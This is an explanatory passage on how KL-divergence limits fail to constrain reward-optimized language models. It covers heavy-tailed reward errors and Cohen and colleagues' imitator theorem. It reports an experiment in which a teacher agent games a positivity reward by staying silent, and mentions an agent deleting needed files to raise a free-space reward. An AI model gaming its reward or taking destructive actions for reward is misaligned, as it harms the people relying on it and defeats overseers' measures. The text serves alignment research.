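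If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, a model can get a very high average reward with almost no KL and no gain in quality. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The base model then produces errors above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A tuned model that produces them once in a thousand responses adds at least 1 to its average reward, with a KL of about 0.013 nats. Producing errors above a million once in a million responses adds just as much, with a KL of about 0.00003 nats. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, each of these changes would require a KL of about 1 nat, so using larger, rarer errors wouldn't bring the KL close to zero.

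The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. Under the usual penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL will keep growing. They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a fixed value, where making the rare errors more extreme can be an easier way to raise the reward than improving ordinary responses.

They also tested two reward models, built on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The highest-scoring text their search found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. So the extreme failure seems unlikely with these reward models. It also can't occur when the reward is always zero or one, as in much of RLVR, because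 such a reward has no extreme values.

But light tails aren't enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues' guarantee of good results also requires the errors to be independent of true quality, and they doubt that this holds in practice. They suspect that dependence is why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell under heavy optimization. The disk-space case clearly violates the condition, because deleting things that people need raises the reward for free space and also causes the harm.

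### Unfamiliar situations

Cohen and colleagues raise a different objection to the argument. Their theorem shows that even if developers have a base model that imitates trustworthy people and limit the KL divergence from it, this limit may restrain an agent very little in situations new to the base model.

The proof uses an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour so far. Each additional bit of length halves a program's initial weight. For any program that imitates careful people, there is a longer one that does the same until an event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns a nearly maximal reward. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so past data doesn't favour either one.

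If the change takes 20 extra bits, the longer program has at least 1/2²⁰ (about one in a million) of the shorter one's weight. The imitator must therefore give the switch at least that much probability, so an agent can make the switch certain while moving at most 13.9 nats from the imitator. The people being imitated might never behave this way under any circumstances, but the imitator has too little evidence to rule it out.

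More training data doesn't directly reduce the distance. It only leaves fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The 20-bit figure is only illustrative. A program that plans for reward might need 1,000 extra bits, which would raise the limit to 693 nats. A short answer would stay far below that, but an agent that differs from its base by 0.05 nats per token would reach it after about 14,000 tokens. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, and real language models only roughly resemble it. The theorem is best read as a warning that imitating people more accurately won't necessarily make a KL limit safe.

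#### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student and was also the reference for the KL. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, with a strict limit of 10 or 20 nats on the agent's total KL. They first tried an ordinary per-token penalty, but the agent either kept to a rewarding strategy despite the penalty once it found one, or never learned anything.

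The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and when both sides stayed silent, many such replies fitted into one episode. Most of the KL divergence came early on, as the agent established the pattern. After that, staying silent added very little, because the base model also gave a high probability to the pattern continuing. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent could also switch to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies.

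An agent kept within 10 nats of its base model can do with certainty anything that the base model does at least once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the base model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the base model had learned to predict.

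GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Longer episodes with the same total KL budget have a lower KL per token, but they didn't make the agent's silence less frequent, and with 20 nats they made it more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL rather than the KL per token.

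This was a small experiment with a deliberately poor reward, and the resulting silence was unhelpful but far less serious than a destructive act. The results also exclude one of the four 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others, so they describe only agents that had optimized successfully. Even so, the agents' behavior changed completely within a KL budget that many published runs exceed. They never had to write anything the base model considered extremely unlikely, since an empty line is ordinary text.

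#### An imitator that asks for help

Some other measures are worse than KL, so Cohen and colleagues don't conclude that developers should abandon it. If developers instead limit total variation distance, which is based on plain differences between probabilities, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. A finite KL at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference remains impossible.

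They propose changing the reference instead. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about what a careful person would do and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose that under one hypothesis the person deletes a folder 10% of the time and keeps it 90%, while under another the person always keeps it. The imitator then deletes the folder with probability 0, keeps it with probability 0.9, and asks a human with the remaining probability of 0.1.

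If one of the hypotheses is correct, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the real person would, so any limit on the KL from the imitator also limits the KL from the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models, and it would need people available to answer questions. It might also prevent an agent from doing useful things that no person would think of.
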